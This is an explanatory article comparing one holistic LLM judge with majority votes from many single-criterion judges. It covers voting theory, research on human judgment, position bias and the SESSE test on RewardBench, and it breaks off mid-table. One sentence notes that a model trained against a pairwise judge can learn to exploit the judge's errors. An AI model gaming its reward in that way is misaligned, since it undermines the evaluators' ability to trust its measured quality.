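# Many single-criterion LLM judges with majority voting, compared with one holistic LLM judge

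## The two ways of judging and the terms needed to compare them

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to assess the output of another model or a person. It may score a single answer, rank several, or make a pairwise judgment, which means deciding which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers use LLM judges because human assessment of long, open-ended text is slow and expensive, and programs can't check much of that text for correctness.

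A developer who wants a pairwise judgment can ask the model which answer is better overall. The developer can instead ask several narrower questions, each about one quality such as factual accuracy or clarity, and let the majority of the replies decide. It is not obvious which method gives better verdicts, or whether any gain is worth the extra calls to the model.

### What pairwise judgments are used for

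One use is ranking models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes GDPval-AA, a benchmark in which AI agents produce files for 220 professional tasks. A judge model reads two submissions and decides which responds better to the task. A statistical model then turns the wins and losses into one rating per agent. The company's *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes a second benchmark, built around office projects that run over several weeks, which splits the comparison into two questions: which deliverable is more thorough, rigorous and well supported, and which is more professionally presented. Each question produces its own rating, and the company later combines these ratings with the results of pass-or-fail checks instead of taking a majority vote.

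The other main use is training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the model being trained writes a group of answers to one prompt, a pairwise judge compares them, and each answer's reward is its average win rate against the others. Training this way took roughly six times as long as training with a judge that scored answers one at a time. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also uses pairwise judging for tasks without checkable answers, on the grounds that relative judgments help there. Judge errors do more harm in training than on a leaderboard, because the model can learn to exploit them.

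### The two designs as procedures

A holistic judge gives one overall verdict in one call, which is a single request to the model and its reply. The prompt contains the user's question, the two answers labelled A and B, and an instruction to say which is better. The judge may write out some reasoning before giving its verdict.

A judge can be holistic even if its prompt lists several criteria. The holistic prompt in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) names six, including helpfulness and accuracy. A training prompt in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the judge compare both answers on instruction following, relevance, completeness, safety and style. In both cases the judge still returns a single choice, and the prompt leaves the model to weigh the criteria, such as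 a factual error against a clearer style.

The alternative takes that weighing away from the model. It needs a rubric, meaning a list of K criteria, and then runs as follows:

1. For each criterion, send a separate call with the user's question, both answers and that criterion alone. Each such call is a narrow judge.
2. Record the reply as a criterion vote: A, B, or NA. An NA is an abstention, meaning that the criterion does not apply or that the judge cannot assess it.
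3. Drop the abstentions and count the remaining votes. The answer with more votes wins, and equal counts make a tie.

*SESSE* (Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef, 2026) describes a system of this kind built at Apple. Each question is conditional and asks which response better satisfies a certain property if a certain condition holds. When the condition does not hold, for example when the question is about code but the user requested a poem, the judge returns NA and its vote is not counted.

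### An example with five criteria

Suppose a user asks what the boiling point of water is on the summit of Mount Everest. Answer A reads: "About 70 °C." Answer B reads: "Water boils at 100 °C everywhere. On Everest it only takes longer to get there, because the air around the pot is so cold. Take a windproof stove!"

A holistic judge receives all of this at once. If it knows the physics it will probably reply A, since B is wrong about the one thing the user wanted to know. Five narrow judges might vote like this:

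| Criterion | Question in the call | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Which answer is more accurate? | A |
| Explanation | Which answer gives more of a reason? | B |
| Detail | Which answer is more detailed? | B |
| Tone | Which answer is friendlier? | B |
| Sources | If either answer cites sources, whose are better? | NA |

The abstention is not counted, so B wins by 3 votes to 1. Each narrow judge answered its own question sensibly, but the majority still picked the false answer because of two features of the rubric. Accuracy counts for no more than friendliness, and the questions about explanation and detail measure nearly the same thing, so B gets two votes for one merit. Correlated votes like these are a central problem for any voting scheme. A different list of criteria would have given a different winner.

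The example is set up to favour the holistic judge over counting votes. A holistic judge can err in the opposite way, by letting an answer's confident tone or length affect its whole verdict, where a judge assessing only accuracy would have kept to the facts.

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and safety, and on overall quality. The specific criteria conflicted in 225 pairs (10.2%), meaning that the annotator preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another. Annotators called a tie in 72.4% of the judgments on truthfulness and 94.6% of those on safety. If narrow judges voted as these people did, the counting rule could change the winner in only about a tenth of the pairs. A longer rubric, or a judge that rarely calls a tie, would presumably produce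 more conflicts.

### Many questions, many models, many repeats

"Many judges" can mean three different things, which are not carefully distinguished in the literature. The first is a set of narrow judges, as described above, which answer K different questions and may all be the same model. The second is a model panel, in which different models answer the same question. The third is one model that answers the same question several times, with the majority answer taken as the verdict.

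The three methods address different weaknesses. Repeating a question averages out randomness in the model's replies. A panel of different models can average out each model's quirks, to the extent that the others don't share them. Asking about each criterion separately changes what the model attends to in each call and uses a fixed rule to combine the results, but it doesn't directly average out randomness or quirks.

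Repeating the same prompt helps fairly little with current models, because they usually return the same verdict. When Lukassen and colleagues sent the same prompts twice to five models from 2026, the models gave the same verdict both times in 90.7% to 98.2% of cases on a set of 439 varied user questions.

The two designs can be combined. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source grading framework that makes one call for every pairing of a judge model with a criterion, so three models and five criteria take fifteen calls. The word "jury" can also blur the difference between the designs. *Judge or Jury* (Maurice, 2024), a blog post for a company that sells an evaluation model, defines a jury as several small models that typically each assess their own criterion, but then discusses research on panels of models as evidence about juries in general. Results for panels,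 good or bad, are not evidence about whether one model does better with many questions. For example, Mikhailov and colleagues found that majority votes among several judge models did not beat the best single judge, but they combined votes only across models, not across criteria.

### Two comparisons that need to stay apart

A third design, the whole-rubric call, falls between the holistic judge and the narrow judges. The judge reads all the criteria in one call and returns a verdict on each.

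| Design | Calls per pair | Verdicts per pair | What combines the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic judge | 1 | 1 | The model |
| Whole-rubric call | 1 | K | A counting rule |
| Narrow judges | K | K | A counting rule |

Going from the first row to the last replaces one overall verdict with several criterion verdicts combined by a rule, and it also increases the number of calls. If narrow judges beat a holistic judge, that result alone doesn't show which change was responsible. If a whole-rubric call does just as well, most of the K calls were a waste of money.

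Evidence on the kind of verdict comes from tests like Lee and colleagues', which compared the majority of their criterion votes with one overall verdict from the same model. Those two methods are the first and last rows, so the number of calls differs too. Mikhailov and colleagues varied only the number of calls by having judges compare each pair on the same five points, either all in one call or each in a separate call. One of the five points was overall quality, which the researchers did not derive from votes on the other four.

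Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, likewise ran judges both one criterion at a time and on whole rubrics, but on single submissions rather than pairs. They prefer a separate call for each criterion because of the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality influences their ratings of others. They call the whole-rubric mode "holistic", although the judge still returns one verdict per criterion. In *Autorubric*, the same two researchers use "holistic" for a rubric that yields a single overall score, so readers need to check how many verdicts a "holistic" judge returns.

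### Accuracy and Cohen's kappa

Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict matches the label, the answer that someone has marked as better. How meaningful it is depends on where the labels came from and which pairs are counted. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, one annotator labelled each pair and another person reviewed the work. Lukassen and colleagues took some of their labels from public training data, and warn that some of the rejected answers there may be as good as the chosen ones. Lee and colleagues leave out tied pairs, so their accuracy should be read alongside coverage, the share of pairs on which the method reached a decision.

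High accuracy can be empty when one label dominates. A judge that called every pair a tie on safety would match 94.6% of the safety labels in *PRIMEAPE* without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a human annotator each choose A or B on 100 pairs. Both choose A on 45 pairs and both choose B on 25, so the observed agreement is 0.70. On 20 pairs the judge chooses A and the human chooses B, and on the remaining 10 the judge chooses B and the human chooses A. In total, the judge chooses A 65 times and the human chooses it 55 times. By chance, they would both choose A with probability 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.3575 and both choose B with probability 0.35 × 0.45 = 0.1575, so the expected agreement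 is 0.515. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that always answers "tie" would get 0.

The correction for chance can be large. In *Autorubric*, two judge models graded research reports against a long list of yes-or-no criteria and gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, but kappa was only 0.53. These figures imply that the two judges would have agreed on about 54% of the verdicts by chance. For ratings on an ordered scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats a one-level disagreement as less serious than a three-level one.

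### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a verdict from one order reflects the sum of the judge's preference and its position bias, so separating the two requires verdicts from both orders. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates them with simple arithmetic on verdicts scored from +2 (the answer in first place is much better) to −2 (the answer in second place is much better). If a judge gives +2 when A comes first and 0 when B comes first, its preference for A is half the difference, (2 − 0)/2 = 1, and its bias towards first place is half the sum, (2 + 0)/2 = 1.

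The size of the position bias depends heavily on the model. Lukassen and colleagues found that, in two judge models from 2024, swapping the answers changed 37 and 21 more verdicts out of 100 than repeating the prompt did. In the five models from 2026, the difference was at most 6. Small open models are still much more biased. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested four of them on 100 pairs with randomness in generation switched off. Repeating the same order changed no verdicts, but swapping the answers changed 19 to 47, depending on the model. In a panel of four open models in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), 55.4% of pairs got a different winner after the swap, which is more than the 50% expected from coin tosses.

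Majority voting does not remove position bias by itself. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), majority verdicts from GPT-4o-mini went to the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. The same could happen with single-criterion judges. If answer A comes first in all five calls, a bias towards the first answer pushes all five votes towards A. The bias can also vary in strength between criteria. Across the twelve judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested, it was strongest for relevance and weakest for naturalness.

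The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) keeps a winner only if it wins both times, and reports the remaining pairs separately as order-sensitive. This doubles the number of calls, so judging five criteria separately takes ten calls per pair. Artificial Analysis and Lee and colleagues instead randomise the order, which avoids the extra calls. Over many pairs, the bias then doesn't systematically favour either side, but position may still affect any single verdict.

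When a single call scores the whole rubric, the order of the criteria can also affect the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that swapping the criteria changed scores enough to considerably affect the ranking of answers, and recommends shuffling the criteria.

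## What voting theory and research on human judgment predict

Voting theory and psychology both offer support for using many narrow judgments instead of one broad one. Voting theory gives conditions under which a majority is right more often than its individual members. Psychologists have found that people often judge better when they rate each part of something separately and a formula combines the ratings. But both fields studied people, and voting theory in particular applies poorly to judges that each assess a single criterion.

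### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement of his result. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently, so knowing that one erred doesn't help predict whether the others did. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to rule out ties) and approaches 1 as the group grows.

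Take five voters who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The factors 10 and 5 count the ways to choose which voters are right. The sum is 0.837, so five voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 83.7% of the time, and nine such voters do so 90.1% of the time. Weaker voters gain less from voting. Five who are each right 55% of the time reach only 59.3%. Voting lowers accuracy when each voter is right less than half the time, so five voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority 31.7% of the time.

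If criterion votes behaved like this, a developer could turn a 70% judge into an 84% judge for the price of four extra calls.

### Why criterion votes break the assumptions

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that every vote is right or wrong about the same fact, such as whether a defendant committed the crime. Single-criterion judges don't meet this assumption because each answers a different question. For example, a judge asked only about clarity can correctly vote for the clearer answer even when that answer is worse overall.

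The relevant p is therefore the probability that a vote on one criterion goes to the answer that is better overall. Suppose a narrow judge identifies the clearer answer 95% of the time, and the clearer answer is also the better one in 60% of pairs. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to overall quality, its vote goes to the better answer with probability 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.59. A perfect judge of clarity would only raise this to 0.60. Splitting up the question may well make each part easier to answer, but even correct answers about one criterion can be poor predictors of the overall quality the developer cares about.

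Criteria also differ in how often they favor the better answer, which violates the assumption of equal competence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding less competent voters lowers the group's average competence but also gives the group more chances to overrule individual errors. The net effect can be that the majority is wrong more often. Suppose the vote on factual accuracy goes to the better answer 90% of the time, and a developer adds two independent votes that do so 60% of the time. The majority is right if the accuracy vote is right and at least one other vote agrees (0.9 × 0.84), or if the accuracy vote is wrong and both others are right (0.1 × 0.36). That comes to 79.2%, compared with 90% for the accuracy vote alone. People who write rubrics presumably think of the most important criteria first, so the last criteria on a long list are likely to be the least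 reliable.

Enough independent 60% votes would eventually make up the loss, but votes from one model aren't independent. Sending each criterion in a separate call only keeps the narrow judges from seeing each other's replies. A secret ballot does the same for human voters, and the encyclopedia calls it a tempting mistake to infer statistical independence from that. Voters who see the same evidence and think in the same concepts tend to make the same mistakes. Narrow judges built on one model read the same two answers and have the same training. If the model accepts a wrong date in answer B as correct, its votes on accuracy, depth and usefulness may all go to B.

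A small calculation shows how this affects the majority. Suppose 80% of pairs are straightforward, and each vote on them is right with probability 0.8. The other 20% are misleading, perhaps because the worse answer contains a fluent error that the model can't spot, and each vote on them is right with probability 0.3. Suppose also that votes are independent within each kind of pair. The average vote is right 70% of the time. A majority of five is right on 94.2% of the straightforward pairs but only 16.3% of the misleading ones. That is 78.6% overall, compared with 83.7% if every vote on every pair had an independent 70% chance of being right. Adding votes helps on the straightforward pairs, where mistakes are scattered, but hurts on the misleading ones, where most votes make the same mistake. Overall accuracy peaks at 80.7% with thirteen votes, then falls towards 80% as more are added.

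### How many independent votes the votes are worth

One number, the effective votes, summarises the cost of correlation. To derive it, score each of k votes 1 if it goes to the better answer and 0 if it doesn't. Let v be the variance of one score and r the average correlation between the scores of two different votes. The variance of the total is the sum of the k variances and the k(k − 1) covariances:

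Var(total) = kv + k(k − 1)rv

The share of right votes is the total divided by k, so its variance is this expression divided by k²:

Var(share) = v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

With n independent votes the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses this formula, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys, to measure panels of different models. For the straightforward and misleading pairs above, each vote has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and two votes have a covariance of 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.04. So r is 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19, and the five votes are worth only 2.8 independent ones.

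| Votes cast | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

As k grows, n approaches 1/r but can't exceed it. At a correlation of 0.4, about what Kohli measured among nine models answering the same question, doubling the calls from ten to twenty adds less than a fifth of an independent vote. Even at a correlation of 0.1, it adds less than two independent votes.

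The correlation in the formula is between errors, so two votes that both go to A because A is better don't count as redundant. The formula also doesn't measure how accurate the votes are. Suppose a rubric has one criterion for detail and another for brevity, and the two votes always go to opposite answers. Exactly one vote is then right on every pair, so r is −1 and the formula gives an infinite number of effective votes, even though the two votes cancel out in the count.

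### What an equal-weight majority can do to correct votes

Counting can go wrong even if every narrow judge answers its own question correctly.

Suppose a user asks whether bleach and vinegar make a good bathroom cleaner when mixed. Answer A is a curt no, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas. Answer B is a friendly recipe with numbered steps. A wins on factual accuracy, but B wins on clarity, structure, tone and detail, so the dangerous answer wins by four votes to one. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), attribute this kind of problem to the rule itself, which counts every dimension on which one option is ahead equally, however large the lead. For A to win, accuracy would have to count more than four times as much as each other criterion, but then the other criteria would affect the result only when the accuracy judge abstains. Using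 graded scores is a less drastic change. If A leads by 5 points on accuracy and trails by 1 point on each of the others, its total is 1 point higher.

Near-duplicate criteria distort the result less noticeably. Suppose a rubric consists of accuracy, completeness and concision, and answer A beats answer B on the first two, so A wins by two to one. If someone adds "avoids filler" and "gets to the point quickly", the more concise answer B wins both new votes and the majority, three to two. The three concision votes carry hardly more information than one. The effective-votes formula would reflect that, but majority voting still counts all three in full. A rubric with no explicit weights therefore still weights each concern by the number of criteria that express it.

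With three or more answers, a majority of criteria can also go round in a circle. Suppose three criteria rank answers X, Y and Z as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | X | Y | Z |
| Clarity | Y | Z | X |
| Detail | Z | X | Y |

Answer X beats answer Y on accuracy and detail, Y beats answer Z on accuracy and clarity, and Z beats X on clarity and detail. Each answer wins one comparison by two criteria to one and loses the other, so majority voting between pairs doesn't identify a best answer.

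Kenneth May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that such circles arise when people choose by many criteria. In his experiment, as described by Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 62 college students chose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. One was very intelligent, plain and well off. Another was intelligent, very good looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. Choosing the partner who is better on more attributes in each pair produces the same circle as in the table. Seventeen students' choices formed a circle, all in the direction that counting predicts. The other 45 ranked the partners consistently, 21 of them from most to least intelligent.

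May ran the experiment informally and the choices were hypothetical, so it is weak evidence about how people choose. It is still relevant to the comparison between judges, because the students gave one overall verdict per pair, as a holistic judge does, and more than a quarter of them had circular preferences. Asking for a single verdict doesn't guarantee consistent rankings, since whoever gives it may be mentally counting which option wins on more criteria.

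A circle doesn't matter when only two answers are being compared. In a knockout between three answers that form a circle, the winner depends on which pair is compared first. In training that rewards each answer by its win rate against the others, X, Y and Z all win half their comparisons and get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group. Requiring a larger majority doesn't fully prevent circles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that twelve options can form one even if a win takes eleven dimensions out of twelve. If three criteria ranked three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%, would be circular, and criteria that mostly agree should produce fewer. Scoring each answer on its own and adding up the scores can't produce a circle, because totals always have an order (though they can tie).

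### Dawes on adding things up

Psychologists have defended equal weights for decades despite these defects. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes reviewed studies that compared people's overall judgments with linear models, meaning weighted sums of separate scores. Dawes called a model proper if its weights were fitted to predict the outcome as well as possible, and improper if they were chosen any other way, such as by making them all equal.

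His own study concerned admissions to the psychology graduate programme at the University of Oregon. The outcome was the faculty's later rating of 111 students. The admissions committee's earlier ratings of applicants correlated with it at 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. A fitted combination of test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38, and the same three numbers with equal weights reached 0.48. The committee's figure is shaky, since a change in its rating scale left only 23 students for that comparison. But the other studies in the review point the same way:

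| What was to be predicted | Average judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses by a formula | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported |

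In all five studies, even random weights with the right signs predicted, on average, at least as well as the judges. Dawes and a colleague drew ten thousand sets of these weights for each study. Fitted weights clearly beat equal ones only for the psychiatric patients, where there were many cases. Dawes' rule of thumb is that fitting becomes worthwhile once there are 15 to 20 cases for every variable.

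His explanation is that people choose the right variables and recognise which direction is good, but are bad at combining them. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long patients survived, but the coded features did predict survival once a regression combined them. This is the closest human parallel to narrow judges in the review, because the doctors produced both the feature codes and the overall ratings. In the Oregon study, the parts were mostly test results and transcripts. The parallel is incomplete because the regression used fitted weights and a majority vote does not.

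Equal weights work well only if a higher score on each variable predicts a better outcome, whatever the values of the other variables. Some criteria in a rubric may not meet this condition. Accuracy probably does, but detail doesn't if answers can be too long, and a friendly tone doesn't improve an answer that recommends making chlorine gas.

The effect of the weights also depends on how the variables correlate. If X and Y are uncorrelated, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, so getting the weights badly wrong changes the ranking only moderately. Dawes limits this result to variables that aren't negatively correlated. If X and Y correlate at −0.5, the two sums correlate at only 0.50. The choice of weights therefore matters most for criteria that conflict, such as detail and concision.

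In one of Dawes' examples, equal weights settled a public dispute. The Denver police wanted a new bullet, and its opponents thought it too destructive. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, had ballistics experts rate bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers made them equal. This led to a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use, and the city adopted it. But the two risks were almost the same variable in the experts' ratings, so equal weights on the three criteria gave harm about twice the weight of stopping power. That may have been a reasonable policy, but it followed from the list of criteria, and nobody had to argue for it.

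### Holistic and disaggregated ratings

Dawes mostly asked whether formulas predict outcomes better than people do. The psychologist Hal Arkes and several colleagues compared holistic ratings, in which a person gives one overall score, with disaggregated ratings, in which a person scores each criterion and a formula combines the scores.

*Holistic Review in Race-Conscious University Admissions* (Arkes and Dent, 2020) relies for its evidence on accuracy on a meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues, which covers 136 studies in medicine, admissions, sales and other fields. Combining separate scores by arithmetic predicted outcomes better than a person's holistic judgment in about 46% of the studies and equally well in 48%. Holistic judgment was better in the other 6%, mostly by a little. This is strong evidence that a formula rarely does worse than a person, but weaker evidence that it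 does better, since the two did equally well in about half of the studies.

Many judgments have no later outcome to check them against, so researchers measure agreement between raters instead. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, responded to the US National Institutes of Health, which had declined to adopt disaggregated ratings for grant proposals because nobody had tested them on scientific material. People attending convention talks gave either one overall rating or a separate rating on each of five criteria. Raters agreed more on the disaggregated ratings in four of six sessions, significantly so in three, and also when the researchers pooled all six. In a second experiment, with posters, the difference was in the same direction but wasn't significant.

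Better agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. Combining five ratings smooths out some of each rater's random variation, but raters can also agree on a mistake. Alpha Architect's *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses* (2013) summarises an experiment in which 115 people twice rated the demands of their own jobs on 13 scales. Calculating overall ratings with a formula increased agreement between people, but simple overall ratings did just as well on consistency over time and on agreement with job analysts and supervisors. A doctoral thesis, *An Investigation of Decomposed and Holistic Judgments in Multiattribute Decision Making* (1997), likewise found that the benefit of splitting a judgment depends on how the result is evaluated.

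*Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010) used a task closer to pairwise judging. In two experiments, participants rated colleges both holistically and one characteristic at a time, and also chose between them in pairs. The order computed from the separate ratings matched people's pairwise choices better than their holistic ratings did. In the second experiment this held for a set of 10 options but not for a set of 60. The study found that separate ratings, like those from narrow judges, can reproduce the kind of overall choice a holistic judge of two answers makes. Because it used the pairwise choices as the standard, it could not test whether separate ratings improve on them.

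Disaggregated ratings have another advantage, even without an external standard to check them against: other people can see what went into them. Arkes and Dent describe a US National Science Foundation panel that rated research proposals by doctoral students. The panel was supposed to consider methodology, the student's training, the usefulness of the research and its theoretical basis, but gave only one overall rating. Arkes had four panelists rate each criterion as well as the proposal overall, and used regression to see how the ratings were related. Theoretical basis made no significant contribution to any panelist's overall ratings. One panelist's overall ratings had little to do with her own ratings on the four criteria, so she was either inconsistent or judging by something else.

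People nevertheless prefer to give one overall rating, and did so in all three of the 2010 experiments. Some experts think they are right. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, examines the common practice of telling university students in advance which criteria will determine their grades. In notes for a keynote talk, Sadler argues that judging by preset criteria has weak theoretical backing and often leads to unsound judgments. He describes an alternative in which assessors make the overall judgment first and explain it afterwards. This lets them respond to merits and faults that the preset criteria omit.

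### What carries over to a language model

The arithmetic carries over to LLM judges because it doesn't depend on who produces the scores, and the transparency carries over too. If a developer sees a four-to-one verdict in which only the factual accuracy judge disagreed, they know which pairs to look at again. The single letter B from a holistic judge gives no such hint. A holistic judge can write out its reasons, but research on humans gives some reason for caution about them. In a study that Arkes and Dent cite, the factors that 81 British magistrates said they used in bail decisions corresponded poorly to the ones that predicted their decisions. That study doesn't show whether a model's stated reasons are more reliable.

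Dawes' argument depends on people being bad at combining information, which may not be true of language models. Arkes and Dent use the same premise to answer a standard objection to formulas, that the importance of one factor can depend on another. They reply that people hardly manage to use such dependencies anyway, so a formula that ignores them loses little. A capable language model judging an answer that recommends mixing bleach and vinegar will probably rate it poorly, however pleasant its tone, because the mixture produces chlorine gas. If the model handles dependencies of that kind well, counting votes discards useful information, but research on human judgment can't settle whether it does.

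Part of the human gain also came from consistency, since a formula gives the same result every time, while an admissions officer's judgment can vary with fatigue. Lukassen and colleagues found that current models rarely change a verdict when asked again, so there is less consistency to gain. A test score and a transcript are also separate measurements of a student, whereas five criterion votes come from one model reading the same two texts, so an overall impression can influence all five.

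Another mismatch is that Dawes, like Arkes and his colleagues, added up scores, whereas majority voting reduces each criterion to a vote for one side and discards the margin. Their results therefore support scoring each answer on each criterion and adding the scores. This procedure can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and it lets a large lead on accuracy outweigh small deficits elsewhere. The results support majority voting only to the extent that margins don't matter much, as when the criteria are about equally important and the margin is similar on each.

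In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), 151 people answered problems either directly or in parts. Those who worked in parts did better, especially on problems they knew little about. If the same holds for models, single-criterion judges should help a weak model more than a strong one, and results from small or old models will overstate the gain for current ones.

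## Direct tests on pairs of answers

Few studies have had one model judge the same pairs of answers both by an overall verdict and by counting its votes on single criteria. In the closest test, which Lee and colleagues ran on SESSE, the overall verdict was more accurate with all three models. Other methods use criteria but let the model make the final choice instead of counting votes. Some of them beat a plain holistic judge, so the lower accuracy may come more from counting votes than from using criteria.

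### How SESSE builds its rubric

SESSE's criteria come from the judge's own mistakes, so nobody has to write a rubric. Lee and colleagues used the 2,985 pairs of RewardBench, a public benchmark in which every pair has a labelled winner. They set aside 1,000 random pairs for testing and built the rubric from the other 1,985, in five steps:

1. The judge gives a holistic verdict on each of the 1,985 pairs, and the system keeps the pairs where the verdict contradicts the label.
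2. The judge turns these errors into conditional questions. One might be: "If the user asks for code, which response handles empty input better: A, B or NA?"
3. A program converts each question into a vector that reflects its meaning, then sorts the vectors into 25 groups.
4. Within each group, the program orders the questions for variety. It always picks the question least like those it has already picked, so even the first two or three cover different ground.
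5. A language model writes one general condition for each group and merges groups whose conditions mean the same thing. In the rubric that the smallest model, Qwen2-VL-7B, wrote for itself, only 8 groups remained.

For each new pair, the judge reads the general conditions and selects the groups that apply. It then judges the pair on the first few questions in each selected group, and the answer with more votes across all these questions wins. At the largest setting, ten questions per group, one pair takes close to 300 calls.

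The comparison gives SESSE an advantage. Its questions draw on 1,985 labelled pairs from the same benchmark, so they can reflect that benchmark's standard for a better answer, while the holistic judge uses no labels.

### Accuracy on the 1,000 test pairs

The holistic judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The table covers only the pairs on which the votes produced a winner:

| Judge | Holistic | SESSE | Difference |
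|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | −1.2 |
| Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | −6.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | −3.5 |

Counting the tied pairs would widen all three gaps, because the holistic judge was right on about two thirds of them.

Lee and colleagues used McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the two methods disagree and measures how likely the observed split would be by chance. The differences for Flash Lite and Qwen2-VL-7B were significant. The difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash was not, but that doesn't show that the two methods are equally good with that model. They disagreed on 48 pairs, and the gap of 1.2 points amounts to about 12 pairs. If all 48 had a voted winner, the holistic verdict was right on about 30 and the votes on about 18. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. The result is compatible both with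 no difference and with a loss of about two and a half points from voting.

More questions per group helped only a little:

| Questions per group | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Flash Lite | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.3% | 79.0% | 62.6% |
| 2 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 64.8% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 80.1% | 66.3% |
| 5 | 93.2% | 82.0% | 64.4% |
| 7 | 92.9% | 81.7% | 64.5% |
| 10 | 93.0% | 81.9% | 64.3% |

Going from one question per group to ten raises accuracy by 0.7 to 2.9 points. Independent votes would have raised it far more, so this looks like the levelling-off that the effective-votes formula predicts for correlated votes. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy falls with more than three questions. One condition in its rubric covers 51.9% of the cases, and Lee and colleagues conclude that further questions mostly repeat one concern.

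They also tested whether better questions would help the weakest judge, Qwen2-VL-7B. With questions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, its best accuracy was again 66.3%. They infer that the judge's ability limits its accuracy. But the same model reached 69.8% when it gave an overall verdict, so it can judge more accurately than it did with either set of questions. The loss probably comes from splitting the judgment into questions or from counting the votes.

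The two weaker models did significantly worse with split judgments, and the strongest model lost the least. The experiment on people at the end of the previous section had suggested instead that splitting a judgment should help weak judges most.

All three models are much weaker than the judges used in late 2026. By October, Rao and Callison-Burch were grading with GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Repeating the SESSE test with such models would probably require harder pairs, because voting can improve little on a holistic judge that is already right 94.5% of the time.

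### Why RewardBench is hard on voting

The labels in RewardBench mostly don't record anyone's taste. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, chose or constructed pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that people can verify, and had people check them. The four parts of the benchmark differ in what that reason is:

| Part | Pairs | What makes the preferred answer better |
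|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1,431 | It is correct code or mathematics, and the other answer contains an error |
| Safety | 740 | It refuses a harmful request, or answers a harmless one that looks harmful |
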